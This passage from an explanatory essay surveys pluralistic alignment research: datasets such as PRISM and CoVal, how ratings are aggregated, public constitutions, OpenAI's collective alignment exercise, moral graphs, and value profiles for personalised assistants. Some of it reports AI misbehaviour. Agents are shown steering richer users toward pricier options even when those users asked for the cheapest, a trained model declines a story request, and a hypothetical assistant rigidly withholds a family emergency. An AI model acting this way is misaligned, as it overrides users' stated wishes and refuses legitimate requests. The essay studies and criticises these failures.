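Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to collect a public dataset called Community Alignment. Its main predecessor is PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected PRISM from 1,500 people born in 75 countries and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The table also includes Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

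| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for studying disagreement. When only one person judges each prompt, differences between two annotators' choices could mean that they disagree or that they asked about different things. Community Alignment also includes annotators' written reasons for 44% of comparisons.

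PRISM's participants talked to the models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and rated the opening answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings record some of the strength of preference that a simple pick loses, although two people who like an answer equally may score it 80 and 60. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to ask how well any single model could do. In the representative American sample, when participants saw the most popular of the 21 models beside three others, they ranked its answer first 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model's answer more often than not.

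They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group was all men, everyone else tended to be worse off. A group of 100 white Americans chose better for the population as a whole than a representative group of the same size did, but people who weren't white were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-white group.

Surveys are a cheaper source of data. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. The comparisons preserved the variety among people within each country well, but the training experiments pooled each country's data to train a single model for that country. The researchers then asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which answers were more typical of values commonly held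 there, not which answers they wanted themselves. A model can do well on that question while suiting only the people who hold those common values.

### Raters, scales and disagreement

The choices developers make between collecting judgments and training a model can affect the result as much as the judgments do. Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied these choices one at a time in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). Their 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer on the same quality gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

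Men rated answers as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants compared with white participants. The researchers trained separate versions of seven models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's, and those trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. These gaps were small, about three to five percentage points.

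People within a group didn't agree much either. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so a model trained on women's ratings still averages over people who disagree.

The handling of the ratings made a bigger difference. The table shows how much training on each version of the data reduced toxicity compared with no training.

| Version of the data | Reduction in toxicity score |
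|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Agree or disagree only | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority votes suppress it. The amount of data could explain part of the effect. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 examples, while requiring full agreement left roughly 260 answers. The agree-or-disagree version also dropped all neutral ratings.

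But the average rating did almost as well as keeping every rating, although it too reduces each answer to one number. Unlike the majority rating, it takes a dissenter's rating into account. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3. The average's performance is the best evidence in the study that the objections themselves help.

GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of all the trained models, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. Because the scores all came from one judge, the experiment can show that keeping disagreement makes models less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard, but not whether the men, women, liberals and conservatives who gave the ratings would each prefer the result.

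Training for one value also interfered with training for another. Models trained only on toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.243, while those trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness reduced it by 0.159. The combined training didn't make models significantly more emotionally aware than training on toxicity alone. A developer who adds a second value may therefore lose some of the improvement in the first and gain little in the second.

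### What people ask for in their own words

All these methods ask people to judge answers that already exist. PRISM's participants also described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and the next most common value, friendliness and helpfulness, appeared in 23%.

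The 49% wanted different things. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides so they could make up their own minds, and a smaller group trusted processes such as peer review. Others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

Suppose a user asks whether a tax on sugary drinks improves health. One answer reports what most experts think, with sources, and the other sets out the arguments for and against. Two annotators who both value truth most may pick different answers. The reward model is trained on one vote for each, and the votes don't show that the annotators disagree about what makes an answer truthful. Asking the annotators a follow-up question could reveal this, and an answer that gave the expert view and then the main objections might satisfy both.

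People also can't always recognise the qualities they ask for in an answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models date from 2023, but newer models don't remove the problem, because annotators who want the truth but don't know it will still reward whatever sounds true.

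On some points, people wanted opposite things. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. Most people raised neither subject, but they may still care about them, since people writing a few quick sentences may leave out whatever they take for granted. Sorting the responses was also partly a matter of judgment, and two people who did it independently agreed with a kappa of only 0.49.

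Many participants made their wishes conditional. One wrote that the system "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale slightly overstate the problem when they argue that comparisons can't capture the difference between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. A reward model takes the user's message as input along with the answer, so it can learn to favour a warm, chatty reply when the user asks for one, but only if the data include such requests. Annotators also rarely get to say what the default should be when the user has asked for nothing.

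A default with exceptions could settle much of the dispute about whether a chatbot should sound human, because a person who finds a humanlike chatbot creepy loses little when a stranger asks for one. It would help less with disputes about safety restrictions. One participant wanted a system that would never refuse to discuss a topic, and another wanted one that wouldn't help terrorists. The second participant wanted to limit what other people could get from the chatbot, and a restriction that each user could switch off wouldn't do that.

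## Writing one rulebook from public disagreement

If one person wants a chatbot that never refuses a topic and another wants one that won't help terrorists, the developer has to write one rule for both. Since 2023, the developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked members of the public to help with such rules. Anyone can read written rules, but not a reward model's scores, so readers can compare the finished rules with what people asked for and see how the developers handled disagreements.

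### A constitution from American votes

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles in plain language. A language model compares two possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these picks replace some of the human comparisons in training. Anthropic compiled its list itself, from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023, its researchers and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had the public write a list instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

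The 1,002 participants were American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, which excluded those who knew nothing about chatbots. This requirement was added because pilot studies without it had attracted a lot of spam.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution couldn't affect, which left 275 statements.

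Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying two shares:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of one group agrees but only 10% of the other does, the score is 0.095. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so a large group can't outvote a small one.

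Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 too. Matching the number made the two lists comparable and the training more likely to work. The lowest score that still got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, a cutoff that resulted from the target of 95 rather than from a theory of fairness.

The cut-off was strict. The product of two shares is never larger than the square of their average, so a statement could pass only if agreement averaged at least 85% across the two groups. A statement that 80% of each group supported would score 0.64 and fail. More than half of the 275 statements failed.

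### Where the conflict went

Huang and colleagues list two opposing statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both statements, which were among the 21 that started the discussion.

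The finished constitution has 75 principles, including one that favours answers encouraging the common good and another that favours answers respecting human autonomy, but it leaves out the two statements about which value should come first. A consensus test tends to produce this result because people can endorse two values at once, as they do in values questionnaires. A statement that praises one value therefore gets wide support, while a statement that ranks one above another loses the support of everyone who would rank them the other way.

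Huang and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. They measured how much each statement divided people on a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, so people agreed about most of what they wrote. But many of the statements resembled "The AI should tell the truth", which few people oppose, and people who agree on that may still want different things when the truth would hurt someone.

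The researchers acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. The public constitution favours both the answer that is most helpful to the user and the one that is "least scary", and no participant voted on which principle should take priority. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. Whoever proposed the "least scary" principle may have been thinking of sinister machines rather than scary fiction.

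### How the trained model differed

The two models differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues tested whether both models fall back on stereotypes when a question contains too little information to answer. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful.

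When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model declined to take a view. But the public model declined more often on political questions, probably because of its principles about impartiality. As a result, its answers matched Americans' political opinions less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal.

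People with strong political opinions can still agree that a chatbot that talks to everyone should keep out of politics. So this result need not be a failure, even though a representative sample wrote the rules. A developer who only checked whether the model echoed public opinion would miss what people want from the chatbot.

Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. The differences fit the principles, but they are only indirect evidence that the model did what the voters intended.

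### OpenAI's survey of its own rules

OpenAI already had a public rulebook for how its models should behave, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed examples of behaviour instead of reading that document. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts whose best answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their ranking. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

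OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its reading. If the model filled gaps in the Spec with what people usually like, some of the agreement would have appeared under a different rulebook too. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much.

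OpenAI turned the gaps into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the participants' responses and drafted changes by hand. This was slower, but in one conversation the researcher worked out that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally.

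The AI vendor OwnYourAI reproduces the text of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them, so the change mostly clarifies what the Spec already allowed.

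OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support, according to a summary on the website LLMBase. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk that someone would target individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product development.

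In these examples, OpenAI accepted the public's view on a clarification but kept its own where the two differed in substance. Its defence is reasonable, because participants judged single answers, and someone who likes one persuasive leaflet may not have considered what happens when a campaign sends individually tailored leaflets to millions of people. But OpenAI could have asked participants about this. It did not take its final proposals back to them, so nobody knows how many would have accepted its reason.

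OpenAI gave less attention to disagreement among the participants. It says this work focused on preferences the crowd shared, and it leaves disputes in which "no single default will satisfy everyone" to future research. It also says it might eventually define several defaults for different value systems. Starting with shared preferences makes sense for a first attempt, although those are the preferences a developer could most easily have guessed.

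### From rankings to criteria

The same participants also told OpenAI what a good answer should do or avoid. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these criteria as a public dataset. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add and rate their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

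The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. A core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with each other. A language model does much of the merging and selecting, and people review the result.

One prompt asks about the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". All the criteria on the left below had positive average ratings.

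| What participants asked for | What the core version keeps |
|---|---|
| Neither praise nor condemn polygyny | A neutral, culturally sensitive tone |
| Give only the economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary | Factual, cited economic advantages |
| Point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | A mention of how polygyny affects gender equality |
| Include the Islamic context that explains why people accept polygyny | Nothing |
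| Use simple analogies, such as a small business | Simple analogies |

People who wanted only the economics have to accept a mention of gender equality, those who wanted a warning about patriarchal power get something vaguer, and those who wanted the Islamic context get nothing. The analogies remain, presumably because they don't conflict with anything. Selecting for compatibility can therefore keep a point of style that few people would fight over and drop a point of substance that matters a great deal to some people.

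Hitzig and colleagues say the wish for Islamic context conflicts with the wish for no religious commentary. A careful writer might satisfy both by explaining why people accept a practice without commenting on whether they should. The people who wrote the criteria could have said whether this would satisfy them, but participants never saw the criteria that others had added. For the same reason, a positive rating may be the average of more than a dozen people's views or reflect only one person's.

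Averaging hides disagreement here, as it did with the ratings of private emails. If half the raters score a criterion 8 and the other half score it −8, it averages 0 and is unlikely to reach the core version.

Hitzig and colleagues score an answer with the full version by adding up the contributions of all the criteria it meets, then dividing by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, and one that a single person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10, so one enthusiast can count for as much as 16 moderately interested people. They accept that there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

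### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 new participants, each saw some of 140 prompts and ranked three answers to each one. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's ordering of pairs more often, 75% of the time with the full version and 76% with the core version.

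The first figure compares the scores with each person's choice, and the second compares them with a single combined ranking. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair of answers, and the scores match the majority on three pairs out of four. The scores then match the combined ranking 75% of the time, but they match individuals only 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. Scores that matched the majority on every pair would still match individuals only 70% of the time. In this example, better criteria could raise the match with individuals by ten percentage points, but no method that gives an answer the same score for everyone could raise it further.

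Hitzig and colleagues produced the crowd's ranking by averaging the positions that people gave each answer, which amounts to a Borda count. Under another voting rule, the scores might have matched more or fewer pairs.

The 75% figure may also be too high for contested questions. The follow-up used three versions of the answer that the crowd had ranked first in the original study: the unchanged answer, a rewrite to meet more of the criteria, and a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity. The original study used four answers representing different points of view. For those answers, the full version matched the crowd's order for 61% of pairs and the core version for 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly because the sets of answers differed. Still, choosing between points of view is closer to what a rulebook has to settle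 than choosing between versions of one popular answer.

Some of the disagreement may also be between countries. The original participants lived in 19 countries and the new ones in 31, so they form one community only in the sense that they might use the same chatbot. The surveys of values suggest that most of their differences would remain within any one country, but Hitzig and colleagues don't report how much of the disagreement is within countries and how much is between them. Views on polygyny could easily vary more by country than views on most other subjects.

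### Recording reasons instead of choices

When criteria are written down, a developer can test how much a result depends on a contested one. In another CoVal prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion asks the model to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote this can delete the criterion and see whether the same model still scores highest. Rankings alone wouldn't show how much that criterion affected the result.

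But a criterion contains a demand without the reason it is important. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to record what people care about behind their demands. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three prompts, such as a question from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

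If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices in the person's own life and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then condensed the conversation into a "values card", a short list of things to look for when choosing. Someone who answered "pro-choice" might want to help the girl decide without imposing any other agenda on her. Someone who answered "follow the word of the religious leader" might want to help her find people with more life experience. A single reply can do both, even though the two slogans seem incompatible.

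Participants next read stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one card to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value rises more when it is judged wiser than a highly ranked value than when it is judged wiser than a low-ranked one. Most participants (89%) thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

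Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the principles from Collective Constitutional AI as too vague to guide a model. This is a fair criticism of the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", but less so of the method as a whole, because one of the supposedly shared values they cite, "The AI should not give advice", is a statement that Huang and colleagues report leaving out for low agreement.

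*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case for recording the reasons behind people's preferences. Suppose one person would leave an offensive post online because free speech helps people find the truth, and another would delete it because human dignity and safety come first. Comparisons record only that they rank the two options in opposite orders, as if one liked tea and the other coffee. Short written principles can leave too much open. "Be helpful", for example, doesn't settle whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain the concepts, or refuse.

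Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", structured records that limit what counts as a value and show how values support or correct one another. Such a record could help people improve on their first positions. One value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission in it. When two values conflict, people may use a third to work out when each should come first, as they might use respect for the other person to choose between honesty and tact. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical". Their main worked example is the moral graph, but its three authors also co-wrote this proposal, so it isn't independent support.

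The argument is a convincing criticism of relying on choices alone. In the building with the lobby camera, a vote count wouldn't show that a parcel locker might satisfy some people on both sides. But people don't always know their own reasons, so the reasons they give need checking too. Participants in the kidney studies named more considerations than they seemed to use.

### Someone still has to choose between the reasons

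Even after a website records why one person would keep a post and another would delete it, its moderators still have to decide whether to keep it. Appealing to a broader value may only shift the dispute to what that value requires. For example, two doctors can agree that respect for a patient should decide between honesty and tact, but disagree about whether respect means telling a frightened man his prognosis before he asks.

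Klingefjord and colleagues present the moral graph as an alternative to aggregation, but each arrow depends on a majority vote about who became wiser. Someone who sees the move from religious guidance to personal autonomy as a loss can be outvoted, as in any other poll. The results also depend on the ranking method. On the abortion prompt, "informed autonomy" was the value most often expressed by women who had faced the decision. As more participants' judgments were added, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers consider the rise a success because the method gave weight to relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. A participant who doubts that this experience should carry extra weight could prefer the direct count, and the graph can't show who is right.

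The researchers left about 4% of conflicts unresolved and omitted them from the graph. That low figure is encouraging for such divisive subjects, but it depends on which comparisons people saw. GPT-4 first grouped values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other, then wrote stories that presented each move from one value to another as a gain in wisdom. The graph's 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values. Participants may rarely have faced two values that directly conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a persuasive story could sway people. For conflicts in which one side has to lose, they fall back on voting or on separate models for different people.

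Reasons can still make a decision easier to challenge. OpenAI refused tailored political content because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A participant who wanted such content can dispute how likely that is, or propose a safeguard against it. The Americans who disagreed about liberty and the common good will find the model's decisions harder to challenge, because the constitution made from their votes includes both values but no rule for choosing between them. When the two conflict in a conversation, the model will favour one without a stated reason that either group could dispute.

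## Fitting an AI system to one person's values

A shared rulebook has to favour one side when liberty conflicts with the common good. A developer could avoid that choice by fitting the system to each user, so that one person's assistant puts liberty first and another's puts the common good first. Nobody's views would then be averaged with other people's. This approach works only if a system can learn one person's values well enough to apply them to cases that person has never discussed.

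### Predicting the rest of a person's answers

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested this with the World Values Survey. They turned 253 of its questions into 929 short statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and matched each of 93,279 respondents to the statements that fitted their answers. The resulting dataset, IndieValueCatalog, averages about 242 statements per person. A language model reads up to 200 of one person's statements, then predicts that person's answers to 39 other questions, three from each of 13 topics.

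The test has a coarse and a fine version. For a question about life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, the fine version offers four statements, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied, and the coarse version offers two. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for 800 people.

| Method | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
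| GPT-4o, with demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Small model trained on the survey | 74.7 | 60.6 |

Even with 200 facts about a person, GPT-4o was less accurate than a rule that ignored the person and always gave the most popular answer. The gap was 1.5 percentage points on the coarse version and 13 on the fine one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule had everyone else's answers and GPT-4o didn't. The trained model, which was 10–12 percentage points more accurate than the rule, is a better guide to how much personal information helps.

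GPT-4o did about as well with demographics such as age, country and income as with 50 of the person's own statements, with which it scored 60.6% on the coarse version. Adding demographics to the value statements made no significant difference. Even where predictions from demographics are fairly accurate, they are the same for everyone with the same background, so they can't help a person who disagrees with others of her background.

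GPT-4o is now an old model, and its scores are mostly of historical interest. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, ran a newer test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 480 respondents from 12 countries. They hid each person's answers on one whole topic at a time, such as religion or migration, and had the model infer them from everything else. The model's accuracy was 52.1% with a plain list of statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog. It was 57.4% with profiles that the same model had written in the role of 14 sociological experts, or 54.8% if the profiles left out demographics.

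These figures don't mean that models have got worse since 2024, because predicting answers is harder when a whole topic is hidden than when only three of its questions are. Wang and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it fell within the right range. Better profiles improved results by 13.7 points in Britain but only 0.1 in Egypt. Even when the profiles covered every topic, the model got about 9% of the original answers wrong, and 21.5% of those on economics, so some of what a person thinks is already lost when a model summarises it.

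### Learning trade-offs from past verdicts

Survey answers show what people endorse, but seldom what they give up for it. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) examines these trade-offs in the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole. People there describe a quarrel, such as one over asking a girlfriend to stay out of the flat during poker night, and others judge whether the poster behaved acceptably. The study covers the eight most active judges, who each left between 1,782 and 2,857 usable verdicts.

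Their method, SOLAR, works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the values that conflict in each story and works out from the judge's comment which one the judge preferred. Software groups the results into 111 general values, such as "personal autonomy and freedom".
2. For a new story, SOLAR finds five of the judge's old comments that involved similar value conflicts. A story about a wedding might bring up comments about money or keeping up appearances.
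3. GPT-4o reads the new story and the five comments, and predicts the verdict.

The judges did differ. When respect for boundaries conflicted with social expectations, one judge sided with boundaries 90% of the time and another 45%.

Lee and Goldwasser scored the predictions by macro F1, which averages how well a method finds each kind of verdict. This matters for two of the judges, who condemned the poster less than 8% of the time. A program that always predicted "acceptable" for them would be right more than 92% of the time but score only about 48. In the table, a story is controversial if fewer than 70% of the forum's judges agreed on it.

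| Old comments given to GPT-4o | All eight judges | All eight, controversial stories | Two lenient judges | Two lenient, controversial stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 | 64.5 | 56.6 |
| Random, by the same judge | 75.0 | 55.4 | 73.3 | 59.6 |
| On similar stories, with contrasting verdicts | 77.4 | 57.5 | **74.4** | 62.3 |
| On similar value conflicts (SOLAR) | **78.1** | **60.6** | 73.1 | **64.2** |

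GPT-4o scored 72.2 with comments from strangers, so most of SOLAR's 78.1 has little to do with the individual judge. Nearly everybody would give the same answer to many of the stories. On controversial stories, where a personal model is most needed, SOLAR beat the simpler methods in the table by at least three points, but its score was still closer to chance than to a perfect score. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on each judge's verdicts, scored 60.0 on the same stories without any list of values.

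For the two lenient judges, SOLAR did a little worse than a simpler method overall and a little better on controversial stories. Only 269 of their 3,520 verdicts were condemnations, so a few lucky predictions could reverse either result. These judges are unusual only in how rarely they condemn anyone, so the study can't show how well SOLAR would work for someone with rare values. Few people have left nearly two thousand moral verdicts for an assistant to learn from. Lee and Goldwasser suggest that the best check would be to ask the judges whether they recognise themselves in the values the software assigned them, but they didn't do this.

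### Describing a person in a short text

An assistant could use a summary of a person's values instead of thousands of their old comments. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, trained for this task, read only the description and predicted how the person would rate new items.

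The researchers measured how much of the useful information in a person's past ratings the profile kept. They used the model's prediction error, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose. Suppose the average error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with the person's past ratings, and 0.93 with only the profile. The ratings then reduce the error by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, so the profile keeps 70% of the useful information.

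The best profiles kept more than 70% of the ratings' benefit to prediction in all four large datasets, which doesn't mean they predicted 70% of answers correctly. In the invented example, the ratings barely improved prediction, so the profile kept most of a very small benefit. In one of the four datasets, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so it contained no individual people. The other three covered American political opinions, hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations.

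Profiles predicted better than demographics in every dataset that included both, except for political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a lot. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted everyone into eight ready-made profiles, predictions for toxicity and political opinions were about as good as with individual ones. Two profiles kept more than half of the useful information. A service that only needs to know how much swearing a user tolerates could therefore let her choose from a few profiles and store almost nothing about her. Shared profiles lost more information for hate speech.

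People can also read and correct their own written profiles. This is useful only if the wording affects the predictions in the way a reader would expect, which it generally did. When the question was whether refusing a vaccine is moral, a profile that stressed individual liberty led to a 92% chance of "moral", and one that put the collective good first led to a 94% chance of "immoral". Another model, shown two profiles and two sets of predictions, matched them correctly 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

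### A true profile and a wrong decision

The same common-sense reading of the words can go badly wrong. Suppose Nadia's assistant has a profile that begins "values privacy, especially about health". A model wrote the profile from 40 of her past decisions. In 38 of them, she had withheld information, such as her step count from her employer, her prescriptions from an advertiser, and news of a friend's operation from her book club.

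Then her father collapses in another city while she is on a long flight without internet access. The hospital emails her, and her brother asks the assistant why their father isn't answering his phone. Following the profile, the assistant replies that it can't discuss a relative's health. Nadia is appalled when she lands and learns of the reply.

The profile was true, and a rule of always withholding would have matched 95% of Nadia's past decisions, but the profile left out who was asking. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient had changed from an employer or an advertiser to the patient's own son. "Keeps health information private" and "keeps health information from people who have no good reason to know it" fit Nadia's 40 decisions almost equally well, but they lead to opposite answers to her brother's request. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values can explain the same ratings,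 and that the model that writes the profile may pick one arbitrarily.

Adding "puts family first" to the profile would help less than it seems to. The assistant would then have two conflicting values and no way to decide which takes priority in an emergency. Sorensen and colleagues leave conflicts between values within a profile to future research. An assistant that kept some of the original cases beside the summary could at least notice that none of them involved close family or an emergency. It could also have asked Nadia in advance whom to tell if something happened to her father.

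### The private data behind a profile

To learn that Nadia guards her health information, an assistant has to see some of it and watch what she does with it. People who care most about privacy may refuse to allow this, and they will then get a default that reflects other people's preferences. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people create their own profiles, for instance through an interview, so that they can choose what to reveal. That would help, but an instruction such as "never mention my illness to my manager" still reveals the illness to the assistant.

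*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* measured how people react to this exchange. 450 Americans supplied real personal details, including some they didn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An AI agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat. Some agents could use all of these details, some could use only those the participant hadn't marked as off limits, and some had no personal data.

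Participants trusted the agent less, and worried more about privacy, when it could use all their information. When they set limits on what it could use, they trusted it nearly as much as an agent that had no information about them. The differences also shrank when the agent acted on its own but asked for approval before sending anything that looked sensitive. Users of this version felt more in control than people who had to approve every message, and they were better at spotting leaks.

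Privacy worries don't necessarily stop people from handing tasks over to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about tasks in nine areas of life, from travel to mental health. Concern about privacy varied a lot between areas, but it didn't predict how much of a task people wanted to automate once the researchers accounted for trust, expected savings and other factors. A company therefore shouldn't assume that people who use its assistant are happy with all the information it has about them.

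An agent can also use personal data against its user's wishes. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the inboxes and profiles of 32 fictional people, all called Alex, and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The requests were identical, and every agent chose from the same 200 options. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

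Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a gap between richer and poorer users on a neutral request doesn't prove that the agent served anyone badly, since a richer traveller might like a better seat. But some models still favoured more expensive options for richer users who had asked for the cheapest one. These models weighed a preference inferred from the user's wealth against one the user had stated.

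Hiding part of the data didn't reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers blocked information about employment, GPT-5.5's gap on insurance grew from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model relied more on the remaining financial details. Blocking the financial details removed most of the gap. Few users would know which of their emails to hide. A considerable part of the gap remained when agents could read only the inbox.

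### Old views and welcome answers

A profile can become out of date when a person's views change, and the kidney studies found that some people's answers shift within days. The assistant may also make people slower to change their minds. If it picks news, charities and job adverts to suit Nadia's profile, she will mostly choose from options that fit it, and her choices will seem to confirm the profile.

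Sorensen and colleagues suggest that profiles could instead help people revise their principles. They loosely compare this to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two fit. A profile draws general principles from a person's judgments, and she can read them and change them if she doesn't like what they imply about her. This use is attractive, but it depends on people looking at their profiles. In the study of phone permissions, people who received daily reminders to review their settings changed very few of them.

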